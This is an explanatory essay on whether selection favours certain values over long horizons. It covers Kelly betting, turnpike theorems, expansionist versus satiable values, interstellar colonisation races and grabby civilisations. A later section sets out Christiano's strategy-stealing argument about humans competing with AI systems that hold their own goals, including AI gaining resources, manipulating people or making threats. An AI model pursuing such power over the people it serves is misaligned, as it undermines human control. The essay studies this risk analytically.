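The portfolio turnpike theorems in finance give conditions under which an investor's strategy approaches that of someone with constant relative risk aversion as the investment horizon lengthens. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*, trace these theorems to a 1968 paper by Jan Mossin. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, showed that, with some qualifications, the strategy converges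 in this way if and only if the investor's relative risk aversion approaches a fixed level as wealth rises. The investor then comes to act like someone whose relative risk aversion is always at that level, which need not be 1.

Suppose an investor with $100,000 must have at least $50,000 at the end, and has a constant relative risk aversion of 2 towards gambles over the excess. Bonds pay 3% a year, and stocks return 4 percentage points more on average, with a volatility of 20%. The investor sets aside enough bonds to provide the $50,000 and, by the formula in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (2014), puts half of the rest in stocks, whatever the horizon.

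With 10 years to go, the reserve takes up 37% of the investor's wealth, so stocks make up 31% of the total. Stocks make up 44% with 50 years to go and 49% with 100 years to go. The share approaches 50% as the horizon lengthens, whereas a Kelly investor would put everything in stocks.

Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, finds that the speed of convergence depends on the price of a long-dated bond, as it does here, and on how quickly the investor's relative risk aversion stabilizes. Dybvig, Rogers and Back (1999), in *Portfolio turnpikes*, object that convergence often takes too long to matter and fails when investors withdraw money to live on.

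The theorems also hold only if wealth grows without limit. If bonds paid no interest, the investor would have to hold back $50,000 at every horizon, and the share in stocks would stay at 25%.

When growth is not assured, an investor's attitude to risk when poor also matters. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) gives an example in which cash loses 3% each period, while a stock gains 10% with 95% probability and otherwise loses 80%. The investor is nearly risk neutral when rich but has a relative risk aversion close to 2 when almost ruined. Over a long horizon, this investor puts 87% in the stock, compared with 100% for a risk-neutral investor and 82% for a Kelly investor.

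Eden and colleagues also show that, unless utility is logarithmic, long-run expected utility usually depends almost entirely on histories with an unusual mix of good and bad periods. In Dai's example, a risk-neutral creature judges the gamble by histories in which 99.9% of tosses succeed, while one with a relative risk aversion of 2 judges it by histories in which 99.9% fail. A creature with logarithmic utility judges it by typical histories, in which half the tosses succeed.

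A risk-neutral creature would therefore gain very little from knowing the future. Suppose it could learn how many of the next 100 tosses will succeed before committing to one option for all of them. It would switch to the cautious option in 99.96% of histories, but its expected number of descendants would rise by only about one part in 10⁷⁰.

### A ceiling on resources

Shulman replied that the proofs concern infinitely many gambles. As he read them, a lineage that keeps accepting some risk of extinction in return for faster growth will almost certainly die out eventually. But the reachable universe is finite, so the rewards for gambling cannot grow forever.

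Hanson's case does not depend on the risk of extinction. In Dai's example the risk-takers never die out, since at worst they replace themselves, but they still fall behind because every failed toss reduces their growth.

The ceiling makes more difference. Suppose a lineage can have at most 10³⁰ members. Cautious creatures reach that number after 15 periods. Risk-takers need ten successes and have a 15% chance of getting them within those 15 periods, so their expected number is about 15% of the maximum. A creature that wants the highest expected number, and has at least 15 periods left, can guarantee the maximum by being cautious. Its goal is still Shulman's kind, but it behaves as Hanson predicts, so selection against reckless behaviour does not remove the goal.

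Linear and logarithmic preferences also lead to different choices when a gamble could end the lineage. In Shulman's example, a lineage with linear preferences values a 1% chance of taking everything as much as an equal split with 99 others, while one with logarithmic preferences would refuse any gamble that risked extinction.

Suppose 100 lineages each hold 1% of the universe, and one of them can repeatedly take a gamble with a 90% chance of increasing its share by a fifth and a 10% chance of extinction. After 25 wins in a row, it holds 95% of the universe and can stop. It goes extinct in 93% of histories and gets that far in only 7%, but its expected share is still nearly 7%, compared with 1% if it never gambles. Extinction never becomes certain because the gambling stops, so Shulman is right that theorems about endless gambling do not settle this case.

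Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many events in the next trillion years that could destroy a lineage. Selection could not have produced a special attitude to the last such event, because it has had no earlier last events to act on. This is a reason to doubt that selection would create Shulman's goal, but it does not show that a lineage that already had the goal would do worse in a single final contest.

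It also matters that Shulman's lineages value their share of the universe rather than their numbers. Dai described a war in a universe that can probably support 10¹⁰⁰ creatures but has a one in 10,000 chance of supporting 10²⁰⁰. Each side must choose between a strategy that works only in the smaller universe and one that works only in the larger. Creatures that maximise their expected number bet on the larger universe and lose in 9,999 histories out of 10,000. Creatures with logarithmic utility bet on the smaller one, and creatures that care about their share would too, because winning the whole of either universe is worth the same to them.

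### Spreading the risk

Dai's other objection was that a large population rarely shares all its luck. Descendants can settle in different places and live in different ways, so most disasters strike only some of them.

Suppose the risk-takers in Dai's example spread themselves evenly over several regions at the start of each period, and each region has its own coin toss. Their typical growth factor per period is then as follows.

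| Number of regions | Typical growth factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 126 |
| 3 | 240 |
| Very many | 500 |

The cautious creatures grow by a factor of 100, so two regions are enough to put the risk-takers ahead in the long run, provided the risk-takers spread out again after every toss. If the risk-takers in each region stayed there, each group would typically grow by a factor of 32, and the luckier group would soon make up nearly the whole lineage.

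Dai suggested that a population splits whenever it reaches a certain size, and that chance then affects each part independently. As the lineage grows, it contains more separate groups, so the lineage's growth factor approaches 500 in almost every history. Risk neutrality then wins both on average and in almost every history.

When lineages face independent risks, even gambles that risk extinction can leave the group larger in almost every history. Suppose each of 50 lineages gambles 25 times, each time with a 90% chance of growing by a fifth and a 10% chance of being destroyed. At least one lineage survives in 98% of histories. A single survivor is 95 times its original size, which is larger than the combined size of 50 lineages that didn't grow.

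Hanson replied that any risk has a shared part and an independent part, and that his claim concerned only the shared part. He is right, but the claim matters less if little risk is shared. Dai thought that almost the only shared risks were disasters such as an asteroid strike large enough to kill everyone, where caution would not have helped. He overstated this, because ancestors who all lived in one region shared its droughts and epidemics. Spreading out also cannot protect a lineage that has misjudged the size of the universe, as in Dai's own example of a war.

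Dai also considered a case in which the tosses are shared in odd periods and independent in even ones. Selection then favours caution in odd periods and risk in even ones. Dai thought it clearer to say that selection favours strategies than that it favours a utility function that changes each period. In a later post, *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicted that our distant descendants will simply value having more descendants, and he treated their attitude to shared risk as a detail.

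### Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule

The economist Paul Samuelson (not Larry Samuelson, who wrote with Robson and with Eden) had raised a similar issue about investment long before. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper written in words of one syllable and reprinted as Samuelson (2011), he accepted that a Kelly investor would almost surely end up richer than he would ("with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me"). He objected that a high chance of finishing ahead does not imply higher expected utility, which also depends on how much people win or lose.

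Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and makes 1,000 bets on the earlier coin, which wins 60% of the time. Their median final wealth is $56 billion if they use the Kelly stake and $340 million if they stake 10% of their wealth each time. But someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 would value the Kelly strategy at exactly $100, the same as not betting, and the 10% strategy at about $2.6 million. Their valuation of the Kelly strategy depends mostly on histories in which about half the bets lose, even though the chance of winning no more than half is about one in ten billion.

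Samuelson had made a related point in 1963, in *Risk and Uncertainty*. A colleague refused to risk $100 on a coin toss for the chance to win $200, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. The chance of losing money over the series is only 0.04%, but the colleague could lose up to $10,000. Samuelson showed that if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach, he should refuse the series too. He would refuse the last toss however the others had gone, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

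Defenders of the Kelly rule have mostly granted the point about utility. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, calls Samuelson's criticisms theoretically correct and gives an example of what can go wrong. In a simulation, gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. In 1,000 runs, the Kelly gambler's median wealth was $17,269, but one run ended with $18. The worst result for a gambler who staked half the Kelly amount was $145. But the Kelly gambler multiplied the starting $1,000 more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, while the half-Kelly gambler did so in only one.

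Ziemba also reports two defences of the claim that Kelly investors do better in the long run. Harry Markowitz argued that if one portfolio will, with probability one, eventually pull ahead of another and stay ahead, it is natural to say that the first does better. He added that this does not give an investor with a finite life a reason to choose it. David Luenberger described investors who care only about how their wealth behaves over an endless future. Such investors rank strategies by what happens with probability one and can ignore rare histories.

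*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) uses the logarithm to calculate how fast wealth grows along a single history, not to represent a taste for or against risk. It also warns that people can justify reckless behaviour if they are free to choose any utility function. Interpreting the logarithm as a growth rate explains why it predicts who will be ahead. But someone with a relative risk aversion of 2, who is more cautious than a Kelly investor, can know the growth rates and still stake 10% without making a mistake.

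Samuelson's objection therefore does not refute the result about selection. Someone who bets according to their own tastes will almost surely end up with a share of wealth that shrinks toward zero when competing with a Kelly gambler, and may be right to accept that. Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over very long horizons, where the choice depends on nearly impossible events. They cite Russell (2024), who calls people fanatics if negligible chances of enormous rewards drive their decisions.

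### Counting histories or counting creatures

Dai later asked Hanson why we should care more about leading in most possible worlds than about taking over the few worlds that contain most of the creatures. Counting worlds gives very different results from counting creatures, even for the same competition.

Suppose we pick a history at random according to its probability, and then pick a creature at random from it. After ten periods of Dai's example, there is an 84% chance that this creature descends from the cautious line. If we also weight each history by the number of creatures in it, as if we were drawing one creature from all possible histories at once, that chance falls to about one in ten million. About 99% of the creatures we might draw this way live in the one history out of 1,024 in which every toss succeeded.

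The second method corresponds to the self-indication assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all the creatures that might have existed. Dai pointed out that Hanson had endorsed this rule and so should expect to descend from creatures that maximised their expected number of descendants. Hanson replied that we have little reason to expect to see selection produce such creatures.

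Another commenter suggested reversing the inference and treating people's dislike of risk as evidence about which way of counting is right. Dai doubted that this would work. Each extra unit of wealth adds fewer children than the last, so creatures that maximised their expected number of descendants would also be cautious about risking wealth.

Winning in almost every history and winning on average nearly coincide when luck is independent, because the lucky and the unlucky live in the same world. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, 2023) finds that people who had untypical luck eventually hold nearly all the wealth. If each risk-taker in Dai's example tossed its own coin, 99% of the line's members after ten periods would descend from ancestors who had all won. When luck is shared, the histories with very large populations are only possibilities, unless every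 history really happens, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

A forecast of who will lead should weight each history by its probability, not by how many creatures it contains. After ten periods, the cautious creatures have an 83% chance of being in the majority. The number of creatures does matter to someone who is deciding what to aim for and values each additional descendant equally, which gives them a reason to take the gamble even though it will probably leave their lineage far behind.

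## Do values that want expansion outgrow values that can be satisfied?

Almost every competitor so far has wanted more of something, whether wealth, consumption or descendants. But some values have a limit. A monastery may want enough land to feed its monks and have no use for any more. Such values are satiable, because a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy them. Expansionist values always gain from controlling more. Several writers on the far future argue that agents with expansionist values will end up with nearly everything. The argument has four premises:

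1. Some agents have satiable values and others have expansionist ones.
2. Agents with satiable values stop acquiring resources once they are satisfied, while agents with expansionist values keep reinvesting.
3. Agents keep their values and pass them on to their successors.
4. Open resources exist, which agents can claim without taking them from anyone else.

The satiable agents' share of all resources in use therefore keeps falling as long as open resources remain, and falls towards zero if they never run out. Nobody has observed such a contest between civilisations, so this claim is supported only by arguments and models.

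The second premise is the easiest to doubt. It fails if satiable agents decide to expand first and enjoy the results later. It also has to hold for whole groups, not just for their members. An order of monks will still expand if it founds a new monastery whenever the old one is full, even if each monk is content with a small plot.

### A model with two reinvestment rates

Two groups each start with one unit of land in an empty territory of 1,000 units. Land yields a return of 5% a year, and both groups use 80% of this to clear more land, so their holdings grow by 4% a year. The first group wants only 10 units. It reaches that after 58 years and stops reinvesting, while the second group keeps reinvesting 80%.

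The groups are the same size when the first one stops. After 100 years, the first group holds 15% of the occupied land, and after 150 years it holds 2.4%. The land runs out after 172 years, when the first group holds 1%.

If both groups respect the border, the share then stays at 1% forever. A satisfied group's final share is the amount it wanted divided by the amount that exists. In a territory of a billion units, the group's 10 units would be one part in 100 million, but it would still have everything it wanted.

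Once no unclaimed land is left, the second group can grow only by taking land from the first. If seizing a unit of land uses up resources worth half a unit, the second group gains more than it loses. If it uses up two units' worth, a group that only wants resources will leave its neighbour alone. But the second group now has 99 times the income of the first, so it can sustain a war that leaves it with fewer resources.

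The spread of farming supports the claim that faster growth wins territory when the amount of land is fixed. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Foragers on some remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans, kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them. The farmers' growing numbers were enough to displace the foragers without expansionist values, so the example provides little evidence about the values behind faster growth.

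Space offers new territory, but only at a limited rate. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that even colonisation at the speed of light would increase resources only as a power of time, while a population can grow exponentially. A sphere that has been expanding at a steady speed for 1,000 years grows in volume by 33% over the next century, while a population growing continuously at 4% a year would multiply 55-fold. Expansionists would therefore soon fill the space they had reached, and their growth would then depend on how fast they could reach more.

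### The race at the frontier

A small difference in speed can matter more when the first to arrive keeps the territory than when everyone can already reach it. Imagine two types of colonist who travel between stars in hops of 10 light-years, at half the speed of light. One type spends 20 years at each stop building new probes. The other spends a third of its output on art and leisure, so the same work takes it 30 years. The first type advances 10 light-years every 40 years, and the second every 50. When the second type arrives at a star 200 light-years from home, the first will have been there for 200 years.

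Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built a model of this race. Colonists send out "seeds", probes that can each grow into a colony, to "oases" such as stars. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever lands first gets them. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast, far and well protected those seeds will be. The expected number of new colonies from each old one is

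G = R/(C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has built a launcher, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Staying longer raises R. Faster or tougher seeds raise C, and longer flights raise A.

At the leading edge, G must equal 1. If colonies there averaged two successful seeds each, some colonists could launch earlier or aim further, accept heavier losses, and pull ahead of the rest. This continues until an average of only one seed from each oasis survives. All the growth at each stop then goes into speed, and the number of colonies at the front does not rise.

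Colonists will also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. Suppose an oasis launches a million seeds and one survives. If a better design halves the risk per light-year, one in a thousand survives the same journey, so it is worth using up to a thousand times as many resources per seed.

Sending faster probes also means sending fewer of them. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates this trade-off for a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. With matter equal to the mass of 1,000 probes, it could launch 600 probes at 80% of the speed of light or 280 at 96%.

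Selection pushes leading colonists to use up what they reach because the state of an oasis after they leave does not affect the race. Suppose each year's delay lowers the value of a launch by 10%. A colony should wait while its capital is growing by 15% a year. Growth slows as the best materials run out, and when it reaches 10% the colony should spend almost everything on seeds. It should ignore a deposit that could support growth of only 3% a year, so even in this model colonists do not consume everything. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

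The race also selects for infinite patience with investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier, but the winners discount returns that fall behind it. They are close to risk-neutral about losing individual seeds, because those risks are mostly independent. Hanson doubts that they would be as close to risk-neutral about risks shared across a large region, such as a burst of gamma rays. His doubt is consistent with the biological results on shared risk.

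### Who owns the space behind the frontier?

Most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the leading edge, where the race to colonise has ended. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would need. If so, the values in a settled region depend on which of the first colonists left someone behind to develop it.

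The race selects only weakly against leaving a few people behind, because doing so uses very few resources. Hanson therefore expects the behaviour of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. A settlement devoted to art could last for a very long time, as long as its founders' lineage got there first. This weakens the case that expansionist values will fill the universe, since selection for speed may be strong at the frontier while many other values survive in the interior.

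A slower wave of colonists could also live on what the first wave left. If it moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have covered about half as much volume at any given date. Its members would have different preferences. Hanson's model leaves out such waves, which he considers perhaps its most serious gap.

Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts for many generations. If a central authority kept every colony's values the same, selection could not favor some values over others. He gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction about most of them.

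Sandberg questions whether expansion takes many generations. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, a civilisation could claim a vast region in a few long jumps, which leaves little time for selection to change its values. Such expansion would also use few of the available resources. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send about 500 billion tonnes of probes to each of the million billion stars in a supercluster, at 96% of the speed of light. Expansion could use more resources if rivals who have both reached the maximum speed launch extra probes to improve their chances, or if journeys are so dangerous that they require enormous numbers of spares.

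In Sandberg's version of the race, starting resources can matter more than values. Suppose one group has 51 units of mass and another has 49, and each turns 28 units into probes and the rest into energy. The richer group's probes travel at 83.6% of the speed of light and the other's at 82.1%, so the richer group arrives 22 years earlier over 1,000 light-years. If it knows its rival's targets, this small advantage in resources is enough for it to win all of them.

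Launching too early can also lose the race. In another of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources launches at once and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years if it also launched at once. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. It must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering. Expansionist agents therefore do best when they are patient enough to invest before they launch.

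### Could competition eliminate what people value?

Agents with insatiable values can also lose this kind of competition. Much of what people value, including humour, art, friendship and games, takes time and resources that a rival could put into growth. Bostrom calls agents who keep up such activities "eudaemonic". If a eudaemonic agent spends part of its income on these activities while an otherwise identical rival reinvests everything, the eudaemonic agent's share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero, even if it wants to use the whole universe for art.

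Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly. In the first, people copy their minds onto computers and hire specialised modules, initially for arithmetic and languages and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing everything themselves fall behind. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, workers remain conscious, but those who spread fastest do only dull, repetitive work.

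One reply is that our ancestors danced and joked even when life was hard, so these activities must have had some use. Bostrom grants that they may have served as hard-to-fake signals of health, status or resources. But many such displays evolved to attract mates, which copied minds would not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might also provide the same information using fewer resources. And some signals of this kind have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth.

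The outcome depends on whether the activities that people value slow growth. Bostrom allows that minds similar to ours might be the most efficient, for example if modules for language and mathematics work well only when they are built for each other. He does not predict either scenario, but he argues that past progress gives us little reason to trust where evolution will lead, and that only worldwide coordination could change its course if it leads somewhere bad.

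Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers but hold an ever smaller share of all resources. Secure property rights could prevent the first outcome but not the second, because they protect only what someone already owns, and faster rivals would claim the rest. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster because of what eudaemonic agents could have done with those resources. A group with satiable values might disagree, since it would lose nothing it wanted.

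### Selection within and between civilisations

The grabby values selection thesis extends the argument to whole civilisations. The thesis is that some values encourage expansion more than others, so other things being equal, we should expect the agents who control the most resources to hold those values. This is nearly true by definition. We don't know how strong the effect is, and its strength within a civilisation may differ from its strength between civilisations.

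Within a civilisation, many agents with different values can compete over many generations. For example, a faction that refuses to launch probes until it is sure they are safe may lose the nearest stars to one that launches without waiting. Advanced AI could speed up this selection, or stop it if a civilisation used AI early on to make its values permanent. Only selection between civilisations would then remain.

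Selection between civilisations is probably weaker, because fewer of them compete and the speed of light limits how fast any of them can expand. It would strongly favour civilisations that expand over those that stay at home, but it might favour eager expanders only slightly over half-hearted ones.

Suppose two civilisations start 100 million light-years apart and expand towards each other, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 98%. If they start at the same time, the faster one covers 50.3% of the distance before they meet. If both travel at 99% but one starts 10 million years earlier, the early one covers 55%. When a civilisation arises could therefore matter more than how much it wants to expand. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) likewise finds that the advantage of moving first becomes overwhelming if civilisations can expand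 faster than about 75% of the speed of light. The paper assumes that civilisations neither share resources nor fight over them.

### Will expanding civilisations dominate the universe?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three colleagues, models "grabby" civilisations, which spread until they run into each other. It uses them to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, and planets stay habitable for trillions of years, most civilisations should arise much later than ours. But if grabby civilisations soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, the time of our arrival is no longer unusual.

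Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, argue that this reasoning does not justify confidence in the grabby hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis makes our early date much more likely, its probability also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. If it makes our date 100 times as likely but had a prior probability of one in 10,000, its probability rises to only about 1%.

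Similar reasoning can also point the other way. If grabby civilisations will fill the universe for most of its history, nearly all observers will belong to one and live much later than we do. We live early and don't belong to one, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

Friederich and Wenmackers think the hypothesis may well have a low prior probability because it combines five assumptions. The civilisations must expand at close to the maximum speed, last for a very long time, visibly transform the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The rate at which they appear must also follow a particular mathematical pattern. If each assumption independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%.

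They accept that civilisations that expand fast and last long will dominate if enough of them exist. But intelligent life may be too rare, travel between stars may be impossible, or advanced technology may destroy every civilisation that develops it. Selection could even favour restraint. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once their weapons are powerful enough, so only peaceful ones live long enough to settle the galaxy.

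Such obstacles would have to stop practically every expansionist civilisation. If 999 out of 1,000 destroyed themselves, the survivor could still claim all the space that peaceful civilisations left empty. Friederich and Wenmackers make the same point about obstacles that are merely hard to overcome.

Their other doubt is about how successful expanders would behave. A civilisation that wants to keep expanding after it meets others may do better by sharing space than by fighting to control it alone. It would then have reasons not to transform its surroundings, since visible changes could attract rivals or make it look hostile. It might also let new civilisations develop. If so, a civilisation with satiable values could survive inside a region that expansionists had already reached. Friederich and Wenmackers admit this is speculative, but think the opposite view is at least as speculative.

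*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes an astronomical survey for galaxies in which civilisations had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no obvious cases. This is some evidence against expanders that use most of a galaxy's energy, but not against those that leave little trace. Hanson's wildfire could also have passed through our region long ago and missed the solar system. In that case, his model predicts a wall of activity somewhere in the distance and, closer to us, a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth.

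The civilisations that expand fastest would be the hardest to see, because they would arrive soon after their light. If a civilisation started 100 million light-years away and spread at 99% of the speed of light, it would reach us only about a million years after the first light from its launch did. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* concludes that, if such rapid expansion is easy, surveys today will probably find nothing, even if civilisations have already transformed a substantial fraction of the universe.

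## Can agents with other values copy the winning strategy?

Agents can expand as a means to other goals. Someone who wants the universe to be full of art in a million years needs resources, and will have more of them by expanding first. If agents with all kinds of distant goals do this, competition favours patience without favouring any one patient agent's values over another's. The claim that expansionist values outgrow all others assumes instead that agents with different values stop growing or grow more slowly.

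Suppose four founders each put $1 million into a trust that earns 3% a year, continuously compounded. The first wants to build cathedrals in 500 years, the second wants to pay for poetry then, and the third only wants the trust to be as rich as possible. After 500 years, each of these three trusts has $3.3 trillion. The fourth founder also loves poetry, but spends 1% of the trust's wealth on it every year. That trust has only $22 billion. The two poetry lovers want the same thing, so competition favors one over the other only because of when they spend.

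### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection favours patience rather than self-interest. He imagined that he wanted to fill the universe with happy people while a rival wanted to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano would first gather resources as the rival did, or join with others to stop him, and pursue happiness later, because starting with happiness would let the rival expand unchecked. By this reasoning, the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who today care what happens in a thousand years.

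The argument works only if some resources are useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives money, energy and computing power as examples, but warns that saying they help with every goal takes a lot of idealisation. For example, someone whose ideal is a life without possessions cannot achieve it by getting rich first.

Christiano gave three reasons why copying the winning strategy has worked less well in the past. Animals mostly react to what is near them rather than planning for distant goals, so they multiply only if they have drives that make them do so. Organisations that value growth for its own sake grow more easily than those that want it only as a means. Finally, nobody can pass on their values reliably, since children differ from their parents and a foundation's values drift towards those of the people it can hire. Christiano expected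 these obstacles to weaken if people could build machines or organisations that plan far ahead and keep their values.

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson similarly predicts that competition will eventually produce dominant organisations that care about the distant future and can plan for it, though they may fight over which direction it should take.

Christiano was also optimistic about that direction. He thought that most people's long-term wishes are fairly altruistic, and that a future shaped by a mixture of them would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. His optimism does not follow from selection for patience. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that religious and political fanatics also care about the distant future.

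In Crawford's model, a group's share of the population rises if its values spread faster than average. In one example, people with values like Christiano's start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while fanatics start with 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. Everyone else cares only about the near future and spreads at a rate of 1. The fanatics overtake the first group after about five time steps, when each has about 11% of the population. The first group's share keeps rising to just over 20%, because both groups are still gaining on everyone else, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. After 20 time steps, it is back to about 1%.

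Crawford doesn't predict that fanatics will win. In another example, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading quickly, so one of them is always spreading faster than the group with Christiano's values. But each fanatical group spreads quickly only a tenth of the time and slowly otherwise. The group with Christiano's values spreads steadily, and its share of the population grows from 5% to about 95% by the time every rival has had one turn.

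### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers a contest between people and AI systems with their own goals. The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. They cannot both win, so the second player cannot have one.

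Suppose an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. It assumes that, for any plan the AI has for shaping the distant future, a group of people with equal resources has a similar plan that gives them as much "flexible influence", by which he means influence they can decide how to use later, when they know better what they want.

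Christiano lists eleven ways this assumption could fail. They include:

- People may not know how to build AI that does what they want. If smart AI always ended up wanting paperclips, building it would help only those who want paperclips. Christiano considers this the most important exception.
- Each generation's values may drift away from those of the one before.
- Institutions that pursue some goals, such as short-term targets, may be easier to run well than others.
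- People depend on a healthy environment, and a rival that doesn't can threaten it. A rival could also manipulate people into changing what they want.
- Simple ideologies may win converts more easily than subtle ones.
- An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid.
- A minority may gain more than its share by making threats.

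In Christiano's example, a group with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority cannot copy this threat. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues in a discussion of blackmail, a group that values many human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them.

Crawford adds that people who care about the distant future may be slower to take drastic action, because they know how much is at stake and how uncertain they are. Meanwhile, someone who cares only about the next few years can reshape institutions in ways that last for centuries.

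People also want things for themselves now. If people held 99% of resources and devoted a tenth of that to the distant future, while an AI devoted all of its 1%, the AI would start with about 9% of the resources devoted to the distant future. Christiano thinks this may give the AI a one-time advantage. That is right if people set the tenth aside and reinvest all of it, but if they keep drawing on it for other purposes, their share will keep shrinking.

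### What it costs colonists to carry other values

In 2012, Carl Shulman estimated how much a civilisation would give up by copying a rival's strategy in a race across space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty region at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. The other, which he called the Locusts, only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first civilisation can send out the same kind of probes as the Locusts and program them to start creating happy lives once they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

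A probe would need software and records for navigation, repair and building more probes. Shulman guessed that these might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that instructions about what to do afterwards would add perhaps a billionth to that. Data storage would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow the journey by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, their rivals would be 0.01 light-years behind, which is about four days' travel at close to the speed of light.

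Random differences, such as the distances between stars or collisions with meteorites, would matter far more than an advantage of a trillionth. In an endless universe, even that advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take nearly everything beyond them. But because our universe is expanding, galaxies more than a few billion light-years away are out of reach, so the race would end long before the Locusts could surround their rivals.

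Shulman's figure is a guess about machines that nobody has built, but his conclusion could hold even if the figure is far too low. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a million, a million times more than he estimated, the probes would be 10,000 light-years behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. That gap is about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

Hanson agreed that this could work if the colonists compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use a star system for their own purposes only when it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He noted that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming a probe to wait is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. He also argued that probes could keep their values much longer than living things do, by comparing redundant copies of their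 instructions and correcting errors.

### Permanent and one-off costs

Carrying extra instructions takes very few resources, but satisfying some values takes more. Suppose one agent's values make its annual growth rate 0.1 percentage points lower than that of an otherwise identical rival. A second agent spends 10% of its wealth at the start to satisfy its values, then grows as fast as the rival. The table shows each agent's wealth as a percentage of the rival's.

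| Cost | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points a year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10% once | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With normal growth of 3% a year, a one-off cost of 10% has the same effect as starting three and a half years late. If that cost recurs every century, it permanently lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Hanson applies the same reasoning to firms in *Long Views Are Competitive*. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year, but it is less likely to survive for decades.

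Physical limits restrict how long a permanent penalty can operate. Growth of 3% a year for 10,000 years would multiply wealth by about 10¹³⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth stopped after 1,000 years, the penalised agent would still have 37% as much as its rival. But a one-off penalty can be decisive when the first to arrive takes everything. In Sandberg's example of a race between two groups, the group with 51 units of mass beat the group with 49 to every target.

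Values that forbid some ways of making money can permanently lower an agent's returns. The law bars Norway's sovereign wealth fund from investing in makers of nuclear weapons or land mines, among other companies. According to Portfolio Adviser, excluding companies because of their products, including tobacco and some weapons, reduced the return on the fund's share index by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Excluding companies for misconduct, such as corruption or severe environmental damage, raised it by 0.04 points. Arab News' *Norway’s $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations* reports a total loss of 1.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2017. Twelve years is too short to distinguish a lasting penalty from bad luck, and the gain from the misconduct exclusions shows that ethical limits do not always reduce returns.

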